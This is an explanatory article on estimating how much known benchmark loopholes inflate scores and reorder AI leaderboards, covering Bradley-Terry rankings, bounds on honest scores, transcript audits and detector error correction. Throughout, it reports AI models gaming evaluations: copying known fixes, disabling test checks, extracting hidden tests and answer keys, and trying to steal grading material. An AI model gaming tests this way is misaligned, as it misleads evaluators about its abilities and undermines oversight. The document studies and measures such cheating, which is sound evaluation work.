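# Measuring how much a known loophole distorts a ranking before fixing it

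## When a loophole changes a ranking and when it does not

A ranking orders entrants by score. Researchers and buyers rank language models by the share of test tasks they pass, universities rank academic journals by how often other papers cite them, and judges rank figure skaters by marks. In each case the score stands in for something harder to observe. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives examples from machine learning: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for code that works.

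A loophole, or exploit, is a way to raise a score without having more of the quality it is meant to measure. It need not involve bad intent. A model that finds the answer key on the internet uses a loophole, and so does a model whose answers happen to be long when voters like long answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, counted 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Because flaws are so common, knowing that a ranking has one is of little use until somebody works out whether it moved any model up or down. People can often measure this, at least roughly, before they fix the flaw.

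### Three ways to make a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for marking them. Every entrant attempts every task, and its score is its average mark. In *New Report* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, describes the usual metric as the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items. It distinguishes two things this number might mean: accuracy on these particular questions, and accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. A loophole can make the two differ. For example, a leaked answer key raises a model's accuracy on the leaked questions but not on new ones.

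An arena has no answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the best-known one: a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, the visitor votes for the better answer, and only then do the models' names appear. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. To turn votes into scores it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each entrant i has a strength θ_i, and the chance that voters prefer i to j depends on the gap between their strengths:

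P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The site's software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. A model's rank is one plus the number of models with a higher strength. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the probabilities or ranks, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's strength at zero.

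A small loophole can change a ranking when the models' scores are close. In a sample leaderboard that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public release of its ranking software, the first model leads the second by 26 points, and the models in fourth to eighth place are within about 8 points of each other. If those points follow the usual chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the first model would win about 54 votes in 100 against the second, and the fourth would win about 51 in 100 against the eighth.

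In the third kind of ranking the entrants are answers. A reward model is a model that developers train to score the output of another model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training fits the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward r in the place of the strength θ. For each pair it reduces the quantity

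log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and grows when the order is wrong. An arena stores one number per entrant. A reward model computes its number from the text, so it can score an answer that no person has ever compared with anything, and any feature of the text that went along with "chosen" in the training pairs can become a loophole. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling they generate N answers and keep the top one. In reinforcement learning the score itself is the signal that trains the other model.

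### Five questions that people run together

There are five separate questions to ask about a loophole in a ranking: whether anyone can use it, whether anyone does, whether using it raises scores, whether it changes the order, and whether the new order changes a decision. Arguments about a flawed ranking often treat a yes to one of these questions as a yes to all of them, but evidence that answers one usually doesn't answer the next.

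Wang and colleagues showed that loopholes in agent benchmarks can be exploited. Their auditing system, BenchJack, built exploits that earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, a nine-line file made every test report a pass. These results measure exploitability, meaning how far a score could rise if someone used the loophole as fully as possible, but they don't show whether any model on the public leaderboard got its place that way.

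Knowing that a loophole exists is not enough to predict how often models use it, so somebody has to look at what the models did. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of past tests at CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that models had succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs, and by disabling the checks inside the tests in 0.2%. Both figures are lower bounds. Results can be very different for other tests and models. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that 63% of one model's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known fix.

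Using a loophole does not guarantee a higher score either. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to count *attempted* cheating in its test logs, and attempts can fail. In one case that Rogero recounts, a model tried in eighteen runs to recover the answer key to a web-browsing benchmark and succeeded in two. Even a successful attempt may add nothing to the score, because the model might have passed the task anyway.

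A distortion is material when it is large enough to change a decision based on the ranking, so whether it matters depends on who is using the ranking. A company buying one model is affected only if first place changes, while a laboratory shortlisting five is affected only if a model moves into or out of the top five. Best-of-N sampling keeps only the top answer, so a swap between the seventh and eighth candidates has no effect. In reinforcement learning, however, the size of the reward drives training, so inflating some rewards more than others can change what the model learns even when the answers stay in the right order.

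### From inflated scores to a changed order

Write an entrant's published score as

s = a + e,

where a is the honest score, the one the same entrant would have had without the loophole, and e is the inflation. On a benchmark with pass-or-fail tasks, e has a simple form. Suppose the entrant passed a share c of all tasks through the loophole, and so passed the remaining s − c without it. Now close the loophole. The s − c honest passes stand. Of the others, some fraction q would have passed anyway; call q the honest pass probability. The honest score is therefore a = (s − c) + cq, and subtracting it from s gives

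e = c(1 − q).

An entrant that passed 20% of its tasks through the loophole, and would have passed three quarters of those regardless, has gained 5 points.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the inflation can never exceed c. A complete count of passes through the loophole therefore gives an upper bound on the inflation without an estimate of q, which is much harder to obtain than the count. Using the entrant's pass rate on all its other tasks as q probably overestimates q in many cases, and so underestimates the inflation. Rogero reports signs that models cheat more severely when they are stuck, and if so, the tasks they pass by cheating are harder for them than the average task.

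The formula also assumes that closing the loophole would not change the rest of the entrant's work, which may not hold. An agent that spends half its time searching for an answer key without finding one might have solved more tasks if there had been no key to search for. Its honest score would then be higher than the formula implies, and the inflation would be smaller or even negative. For arenas and reward models, s = a + e still holds, in units of strength or reward, but the inflation has to be estimated statistically because there are no passes to count.

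Now take two entrants, and suppose that j is honestly the better, so that a_j > a_i. The published ranking wrongly puts i above j when a_i + e_i > a_j + e_j, which rearranges to

e_i − e_j > a_j − a_i.

The left side is how many more points i gained from the loophole than j did. The right side is j's lead over i without the loophole. If every entrant gains the same amount, whether one point or thirty, the left side is zero for every pair and the order stays the same. The average inflation therefore can't show whether the order changed. That depends on how unevenly the inflation is spread, compared with the gaps between entrants' scores without the loophole.

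The honest lead is not observable, but the same condition can be written using published scores. The published lead of i over j is false when s_i − s_j is smaller than e_i − e_j. Under the pass-or-fail formula, that difference in inflation cannot exceed c_i, so a published lead larger than c_i is not false. For example, a leader that is six points ahead and passed only 2% of its tasks through the loophole would be ahead without it, whatever the value of q.

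### A worked example

Four invented entrants, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, have honest scores of 70, 66, 60 and 52 on a benchmark. In the first case, all four use a common loophole heavily. In the second, the only loophole is a rare one that works on one task in twenty, and only Birch has found it. Each inflation in the table is c, in percent of tasks, times 1 − q.

| Entrant | Honest score | Inflation, common loophole | Published score | Inflation, rare loophole | Published score |
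|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70 | 40 × 0.30 = 12 | 82 | 0 | 70 |
| Birch | 66 | 40 × 0.35 = 14 | 80 | 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 | 70.5 |
| Cedar | 60 | 35 × 0.40 = 14 | 74 | 0 | 60 |
| Elm | 52 | 30 × 0.50 = 15 | 67 | 0 | 52 |

With the common loophole, more than a third of all attempts end in an exploited pass and every score is at least 12 points too high, but the ranking doesn't change. Birch gains 2 points more than Ash, which is not enough to overcome Ash's true lead of 4. Elm gains the most but is too far behind to move up. With the rare loophole, only about one attempt in eighty ends in an exploited pass, and three of the four scores are exactly right. But the loophole adds 4.5 points to Birch's score, which is enough to overcome Ash's lead and put Birch first by half a point.

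A count alone would have shown that the rare loophole might change the ranking, since Birch's published lead of 0.5 points is well below its c of 5. It could not have ruled out a change from the common loophole, because Ash leads Birch there by 2 published points and has a c of 40. Someone would have to estimate q for both Ash and Birch before trusting that order.

Even when a loophole leaves the order intact, it can mislead people who use a fixed cutoff. A customer who accepts any model scoring above 75 would accept both Ash and Birch under the common loophole, though neither would score above 75 without it. The average inflation matters for such decisions because they depend on the scores themselves.

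The standard summary of how far two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of entrants. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With n entrants there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four entrants make six pairs. The common loophole leaves all six pairs in the same order in the published ranking as in the honest one, so τ = 6/6 = 1. The rare loophole reverses only Ash and Birch, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. When scores tie, a variant called tau-b corrects for the tied pairs.

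Tau would also be 0.67 if Cedar and Elm had swapped places at the bottom of the table, which would not matter to a buyer looking for the best model. Tau does not depend on where in the ranking a swap occurs, and in a long ranking a single swap barely changes it. A tau close to 1 is therefore good evidence that a ranking is mostly right, but poor evidence that the top model is correct. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) worked with 57,477 arena votes on 64 models and found that reversing three well-chosen votes was enough to change the model in first place. When they instead chose 30 reversals to disturb the whole order as much as possible, tau fell only to about 0.985, which corresponds to roughly 15 discordant pairs out of 2,016.

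### Why measure before fixing

This arithmetic is useful because fixes cost money. Engineers have to rebuild the test, and someone has to rerun the entrants. A fix may also take several attempts. Wang and colleagues needed up to three rounds of patching to close the exploits they had found on two benchmarks, and they got the share of exploitable tasks below 10% only on benchmarks whose basic design was sound. Scores from a repaired test are not comparable with the old ones unless every earlier entrant is rerun, and some earlier models are no longer available. A repair can also introduce new errors, as when a stricter marking script fails correct answers.

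Doing all of this for the benchmark with the common loophole would lower the scores but leave the order unchanged. For the one with the rare loophole, re-marking Birch's runs alone would put Ash back in first place.

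## Choosing what the exploited result should be compared with

Analysts can't observe the score an entrant would have had without the loophole, so they have to estimate it. Two analysts with the same test logs can report very different inflation if they estimate that score differently. Before counting anything, they have to settle what qualifies as using the loophole, which decision is at stake, and what should replace an exploited attempt.

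### What counts as use

Looking something up online is hard to classify because programmers do it all day as a legitimate part of their work. CAISI counts it as cheating when the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what the realistic setting would offer. Copying a fix from a newer version of the software, as OpenAI's model o3 did on SWE-bench Verified, is cheating by that standard because a programmer facing a new bug has no newer version to copy. Evaluators can separate this from acceptable lookups, such as reading the documentation, by asking whether the same action would help on a task that nobody has solved yet.

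Written rules are a poor substitute for that test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes prompts from the agency's own evaluations that were too permissive or too strict. The instructions for Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions, did not forbid looking up published solutions. The instructions for CVE-Bench, in which an agent attacks a server through a known vulnerability, forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. An evaluator who applied these instructions literally would have missed real shortcuts on Cybench and penalized ordinary research on CVE-Bench.

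CAISI's *Background* to the same review defines cheating by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the prompt said or what the model understood. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it more narrowly, as an action that is out of scope for the task or that the rules explicitly disallow. That suits AISI's question, which is partly whether a model stays within its limits. CAISI's definition is better for measuring distortion, because a shortcut that the rules don't mention raises a score just as much as a forbidden one.

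Both results also have to come from the same harness. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference. Anyone comparing CAISI's score for one model with another evaluator's score for a different model would have been comparing a model that could use the loophole with one that couldn't.

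### Which entrants and which decision

A buyer who wants the best model needs corrected scores only for the entrants that could be first. Someone asking whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous may be comparing a single entrant with a threshold. Treating every exploited pass as a failure is cautious for the buyer, who doesn't want to pay for ability the model doesn't have, but risky for the safety evaluator, who may record a capable model as weak.

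### Three ways to replace an exploited pass

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It passes 40 honestly, passes 20 through a loophole and fails 40, so its published score is 60%. Evaluators commonly treat the 20 exploited passes in one of three ways, and each implies a value for q, the honest pass probability.

| Treatment of the 20 exploited passes | Score | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40/100 = 40% | 0 |
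| Count them as successes | 60/100 = 60% | 1 |
| Discard them | 40/80 = 50% | 0.5 |

The first two values of q follow directly from the formula for the honest score, which here is 40 + 20q. Discarding the exploited tasks also assumes a value of q. With H honest passes and F failures, the score after discarding is H/(H + F), and the formula gives the same score when q = H/(H + F). Discarding therefore assumes that the model would have passed the exploited tasks at the same rate as the others. For a model that cheats mostly when it is stuck, that rate is too high, and so is the resulting score of 50%.

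CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts when rule-breaking is rare, and having an automated judge mark them as failures when it is common. When it is rare, the choice hardly matters. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, so its score changes by about one point at most however those passes are treated. The highest rate of cheating that Hamin and Edelman report for any of their benchmarks is 4.8% of logs, on CVE-Bench. When cheating is common, marking it as failure is a sensible policy because a model then gains nothing by breaking the rules. But this gives the lowest available estimate of what the model could have done honestly, and readers of a leaderboard can easily mistake it for a best guess.

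The first two treatments bound the honest score between 40% and 60%, a 20-point range equal to the exploited share c.

The bounds depend on two conditions. First, the evaluator must have found every exploited pass, because any that the detector misses are counted as honest passes and raise the lower bound. Second, the loophole must not have changed the rest of the model's work, so the 40 failures must be honest failures. This is often untrue. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that marks a solved puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts at the puzzles, but no guess worked.

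Suppose 10 of the 40 failures in the example were failed attempts to cheat, on tasks that the model might have passed honestly. The honest score could then be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so it could be higher than the published one. The width of that range is now the share of tasks on which the model tried the loophole, successfully or not. Discarding all 30 of those tasks would give 40/70, or 57%. Evaluators should record attempts and successes separately, because neither calculation is possible from a log that merges them.

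### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 evaluation shows how much results can differ under the three treatments. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed, and it published the result under all three treatments.

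| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A time horizon is a measure of difficulty. It does not describe how long the model works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March analysis of its own method:

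P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that arenas use, with the log of task length in place of the opposing model's strength.

The logarithm stretches the bounds. Rearranging the formula gives h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. For example, an invented model might have β = 0.6, roughly the slope that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If this invented model passes 45% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 11 hours. The horizon rises to 45 hours at 65% and nearly 290 hours at 85%. The gap between 45% and 85% is already wide on an ordinary benchmark, at 40 points, but as time horizons the two results differ by a factor of 25.

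In practice the slope β changes too, which can make the distortion worse. If a model passes the long tasks by cheating but still fails a few short ones, the best-fitting curve is shallow and crosses one half at a very long task length. In METR's March analysis, the analyst altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this was a strict improvement, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper.

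None of the tasks in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours both lie beyond the data and depend on the curve keeping its shape there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the log of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. This is some support for the formula within the range of the tasks, but little evidence about a 270-hour task.

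Discarding the exploited runs removed the data METR most needed in this case. The tasks that a model passes about half the time are the best for locating its 50% point. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* illustrates this with Opus 4.6, which passed 94% of the tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour. Its 98% on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore added almost no information. Long tasks are the informative ones for a strong model, and there were few of them. The suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The Decoder counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

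METR normally runs each task six times. If a model cheats in all six runs, discarding them removes the task from the data. METR reports that discarding Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. In a fitted curve, dropping a run has the same effect as filling in the curve's own prediction for it, so the implied q for the missing long tasks was extrapolated from the remaining tasks, many of them much shorter. Those tasks were compatible with a horizon of 13 hours and with one of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

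METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because they depended too heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Two were also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers estimates on this suite unreliable. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That inference is reasonable, but weaker than one based on a direct measurement. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though it says the review did not change its conclusions.

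Sol's rank also depends on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whose Preview version METR had put at 16 hours or more. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 and probably ahead of Mythos Preview, although "16 hours or more" sets no upper limit. Chance makes the order even less certain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains all but the lowest few minutes of Sol's interval under the standard treatment.

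In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evaluations that update METR's June suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should bring the 50% point of strong models back within the range of the data, which would reduce the stretching, but someone would still have to choose a q for every exploited run.

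### When the bounds are enough

Even bounds as wide as Sol's are enough to answer some questions. If an employer wants to know whether Sol can do at least half of the one-hour tasks in METR's suite, the answer is yes under every treatment, because the lowest interval starts at 5 hours. For a ranking, the bounds are enough when no combination of honest scores within them changes the places that the decision depends on. Suppose the model with 20 exploited passes is called Fir, it has two hypothetical rivals, and all the failures are honest.

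| Entrant | Published score | Exploited share | Bounds on honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 70 | 5 | 65 to 70 |
| Fir | 60 | 20 | 40 to 60 |
| Larch | 52 | 2 | 50 to 52 |

Hazel ranks first whatever the values of q, because its lowest possible score is higher than every other model's highest. That is enough for a buyer who wants one model, but not for a laboratory that wants to shortlist two, because Larch's range lies inside Fir's.

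The proper way to check a ranking is to compare the leader's lower bound, which counts its exploited passes as failures, with the rival's upper bound, which counts the rival's as successes. Treating both entrants' exploited passes the same way, first as failures and then as successes, can miss a reversal because q, the share of exploited tasks an entrant would have passed honestly, can differ between them. For example, two models might each attempt 100 tasks, the first with 50 honest and 20 exploited passes and the second with 48 and 18. The first leads by 50 to 48 if exploited passes count as failures, by 70 to 66 if they count as successes, and by 62.5% to 58.5% if the evaluator discards them. But if the first would have passed only a fifth of its exploited tasks honestly and the second four fifths, their honest scores are 54 and 62.4, which puts the second ahead.

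When the bounds overlap, the evaluator needs a better estimate of q, but often not a precise one. Fir's honest score is 40 + 20q, which is certainly above Larch's if q is more than 0.6 and certainly below it if q is less than 0.5. Rerunning Fir's 20 exploited tasks with the loophole closed might be enough to settle the order. Fir would be clearly ahead with 18 passes and clearly behind with 3. With 11 passes, the laboratory would also have to review Larch's two exploited tasks, and might reasonably decide that the two models are too close to rank.

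## Counting how often the loophole is used

The bounds on an honest score depend on c, the share of tasks that an entrant passed by using the loophole, so someone has to count those passes for each entrant. The counts come from transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model did in each attempt.

### What is possible and what models do

BenchJack's near-perfect scores give only a very loose upper bound on how much models use the loopholes. Wang and colleagues restricted its exploits to information and actions available to a model during a normal run, so a model could in principle have found them all. Of the ten benchmarks, only AgentBench had an exploit that worked on fewer than 90% of tasks, because its tasks are too varied for one trick to cover. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. A single-task flaw can raise a score by at most one task,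 but a flaw in every task could affect any number of them, and finding out how much models used it requires reading transcripts.

Real use is usually far below the ceiling, though it can still be large. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history. Its c was about 20 points, and its score without copying was between 61% and 81%. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, reports no significant hacking on four agent benchmarks that the developers knew could be exploited through leaked project history or web search. They removed the leaked history and reviewed all their runs with a model judge and by hand. The result is reassuring about the published scores, but it can't show what the models would have done with the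 history still there.

The rate of loophole use on one set of tasks poorly predicts the rate on another. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks. A table from the same post, reproduced by Rogero, lists a rate of 80% for one prompt and 70% to 95% for four versions that added a plea for honest work. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a similar spread on programming puzzles they had deliberately made easy to cheat on. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, wrote test answers directly into its code on 0.7% of the 145 puzzles with clear rules, and on four of the nine puzzles whose tests contradicted the instructions or rejected valid answers.

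### Sampling the transcripts

An auditor who can't read every transcript should sample them at random, using the same tasks for every entrant. Loopholes cluster in particular tasks. On CVE-Bench, for example, CAISI found several models exploiting the same few tasks. If one model's sample included those tasks and another's didn't, the two models would appear to behave differently even if they didn't.

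The sample size needed depends on the gap between the entrants. If a reviewer reads 100 random transcripts and finds no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about 3% (in general, 3 divided by the number of transcripts). A rate that low could account for a one-point lead but not a six-point lead. For a close ranking, it is better to review every pass, which model judges have made practical. The judge in Cursor's audit reviewed 731 trajectories.

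We can't estimate how often models use a loophole from a collection of known cheating, however large it is. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. METR found the unprompted cases by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and reading by hand, and it produced others by telling models to misbehave, so the share of bad transcripts reflects how METR collected them. The dataset is useful for testing whether a detector works, because people reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand.

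### Writing the rubric and labelling

A rubric turns the definition of the loophole into rules that two reviewers would apply in the same way. A good example is the rubric for the audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks. It counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands show its purpose, such as a command that edits the software that collects the results. A model's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts the agent later reversed or the system blocked still count. Model reviewers read every trial, and people checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The auditors left eleven borderline cases out of the count and listed them separately, so a reader who disagrees can add them back.

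Borderline cases can add more to the count than clear ones. Gabor and colleagues also recorded "heuristic solutions", such as a program that solves small inputs properly and prints zero for all large ones. On the puzzles with clear rules, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, cheated outright on 2.1% and submitted heuristics on another 20.7%. Codex submitted heuristics on 0.7%, and Google's Gemini CLI on none. Including heuristics would multiply Claude Code's rate by about eleven and leave Gemini's unchanged. Most of Claude Code's heuristics would not have affected a score, because they failed even the tests it could see. It passed those tests by cheating or by heuristics on only about 5% of puzzles.

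The rubric must also record whether the model or its harness, the software that runs it, was responsible. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* contains 1,000 labelled attempts at Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The cheating came from the harness in 469 attempts, and the model exploited the task in 373. Most of the attempts came from the debugml team, whose audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* counted cheating in real submissions and drew the same distinction. A harness that leaks the answers can inflate every pass in a submission, so the result is no evidence of how the model would score in a clean harness. Terminal-Bench's rules make a similar distinction. According to its *Leaderboard integrity update*, a hacked attempt scores zero, while cheating leads to removal of the whole submission.

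Reviewers should ideally label what the model did without knowing whether it passed. Someone who knows that an attempt succeeded may look harder for a trick, and then strong models, which pass more often, will seem to cheat more. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that is careful in most ways, but its reviewers saw the original score. Its rubric has categories for each benchmark's known risks, with examples of what to include and exclude. Three model reviewers each give a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections that averaged at least 5. The reviewers saw the score because they were marking which cheating had led directly to a solution, but an evaluator can get the same information by labelling the behaviour blind and attaching the scores afterwards.

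### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

No detector is perfect, and two numbers describe how it fails. Sensitivity is the share of exploited attempts that it flags. Specificity is the share of clean attempts that it leaves alone. The flagged rate combines correct flags on exploited attempts with false flags on clean ones:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

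Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of a model's attempts. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 attempts, 67 use the loophole and 933 are clean. The detector catches 53 of the 67 but also wrongly flags 47 of the clean attempts, so nearly half of its flags are false.

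The correction goes wrong if the detector's errors differ between models. In the table below, the detector flags 10% of attempts for each of four invented models, but its accuracy differs between them.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 95% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 95% | 10% | 11.1% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 98% | 10% | 10.3% |
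| Model 4 | 80% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A small change in specificity matters as much as a large change in sensitivity, because clean attempts greatly outnumber exploited ones. Model 4 never used the loophole, so every flag on its attempts is a false positive. An analyst who applied Model 1's correction to all four models would conclude that they used the loophole equally often.

Such differences occur in practice. One of the detectors that Gabor and colleagues tested flags any change to the test files. Gemini CLI deleted those files on 3.4% of the puzzles with clear rules, but only after its solution had passed, probably because training had taught it to clean up after itself. It made a real change to the tests before passing on 0.7%. The other two agents never touched the files, so this detector's uncorrected count would make Gemini CLI look like the only one of the three that cheated, even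 though most of the flagged changes were deletions made after passing. Sensitivity can also differ between models, because a detector that relies on a model's stated reasoning will catch more from models that reveal more of it.

Evaluators therefore need to estimate both error rates for each entrant from transcripts that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the 10% in the example came from 500 attempts, sampling error alone would give the 6.7% estimate a margin of about 3.5 points either way. If the evaluator had estimated specificity from 200 clean transcripts and sensitivity from 100 exploited ones, the margin would grow to about 5 points, nearly all of the increase coming from uncertainty about specificity. When a loophole is rare, clean transcripts are therefore more important than exploited ones for testing the detector.

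Harbor's results show how much a detector's apparent quality depends on the mix of examples. Its recommended judge, a small OpenAI model, caught 366 of 370 cases where a model had exploited the task and wrongly flagged 2 of 158 where it hadn't, so sensitivity and specificity were both about 99%. Only 2 of its 368 flags were false. On a leaderboard where 1% of attempts were exploits, the same judge would flag about 2.2% of attempts, and more than half of those flags would be false. With only 158 negative examples, the true share of non-exploit attempts it wrongly flags could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.5%. Wang and colleagues also cite several studies that found cheating detectors unreliable, so 99% is probably optimistic for new kinds of cheating.

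Checking every flag by hand, as CAISI did for successful cheating, removes most false positives. The true rate is then the confirmed rate divided by the detector's sensitivity, so a confirmed rate of 2% at 80% sensitivity means a true rate of 2.5%. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because someone has to read unflagged transcripts to find what the detector missed. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 suspicious cases by hand, spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were clean. They describe the resulting rates as a lower bound.

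### Attempts that fail

In March 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. It tried this in eighteen runs and succeeded in two, so counting attempts would put use of the loophole nine times higher than counting successes. The answer key could have added at most those two successes to the score.

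Anthropic later improved its detector and found cases that the first version had missed. The model's best single-agent result had three, which Anthropic marked as wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A separate test with several agents working together had eleven. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those eleven questions, and the model still got eight right, so q was 8/11, or about 0.73. That score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each test lost three correct answers, even though the multi-agent test had almost four times as many exploited answers.

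Attempts can also be very common without anyone knowing how much they raised scores. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this benchmark asks an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software. The 80% figure is strong evidence about the model's behaviour under test, but it doesn't measure the inflation. If every attempt to cheat had failed, the inflation would be zero, or negative if the attempts used up time the model needed.

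### How a small use rate changed GSO's ranking

GSO tests whether models can make real software run faster. A patch (a set of code changes) earns credit only if the program still works correctly and gains at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved. A summer 2025 update (GSO, 2025) ranked o3 first and described the results as neck-and-neck. By November, Shetty and Jain had built a detector for patches that gamed the benchmark (*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, 2025).

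For each model-written patch, Shetty and Jain's HackDetector gives GPT-5 the patch, the relevant tests, the expert's patch and a short rubric. It asks GPT-5 several times independently whether the patch is a hack, and takes the majority verdict. Voting removes some random error, but not a mistake that GPT-5 makes every time. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. These checks show whether the flagged patches are hacks, but not how many hacks went unflagged.

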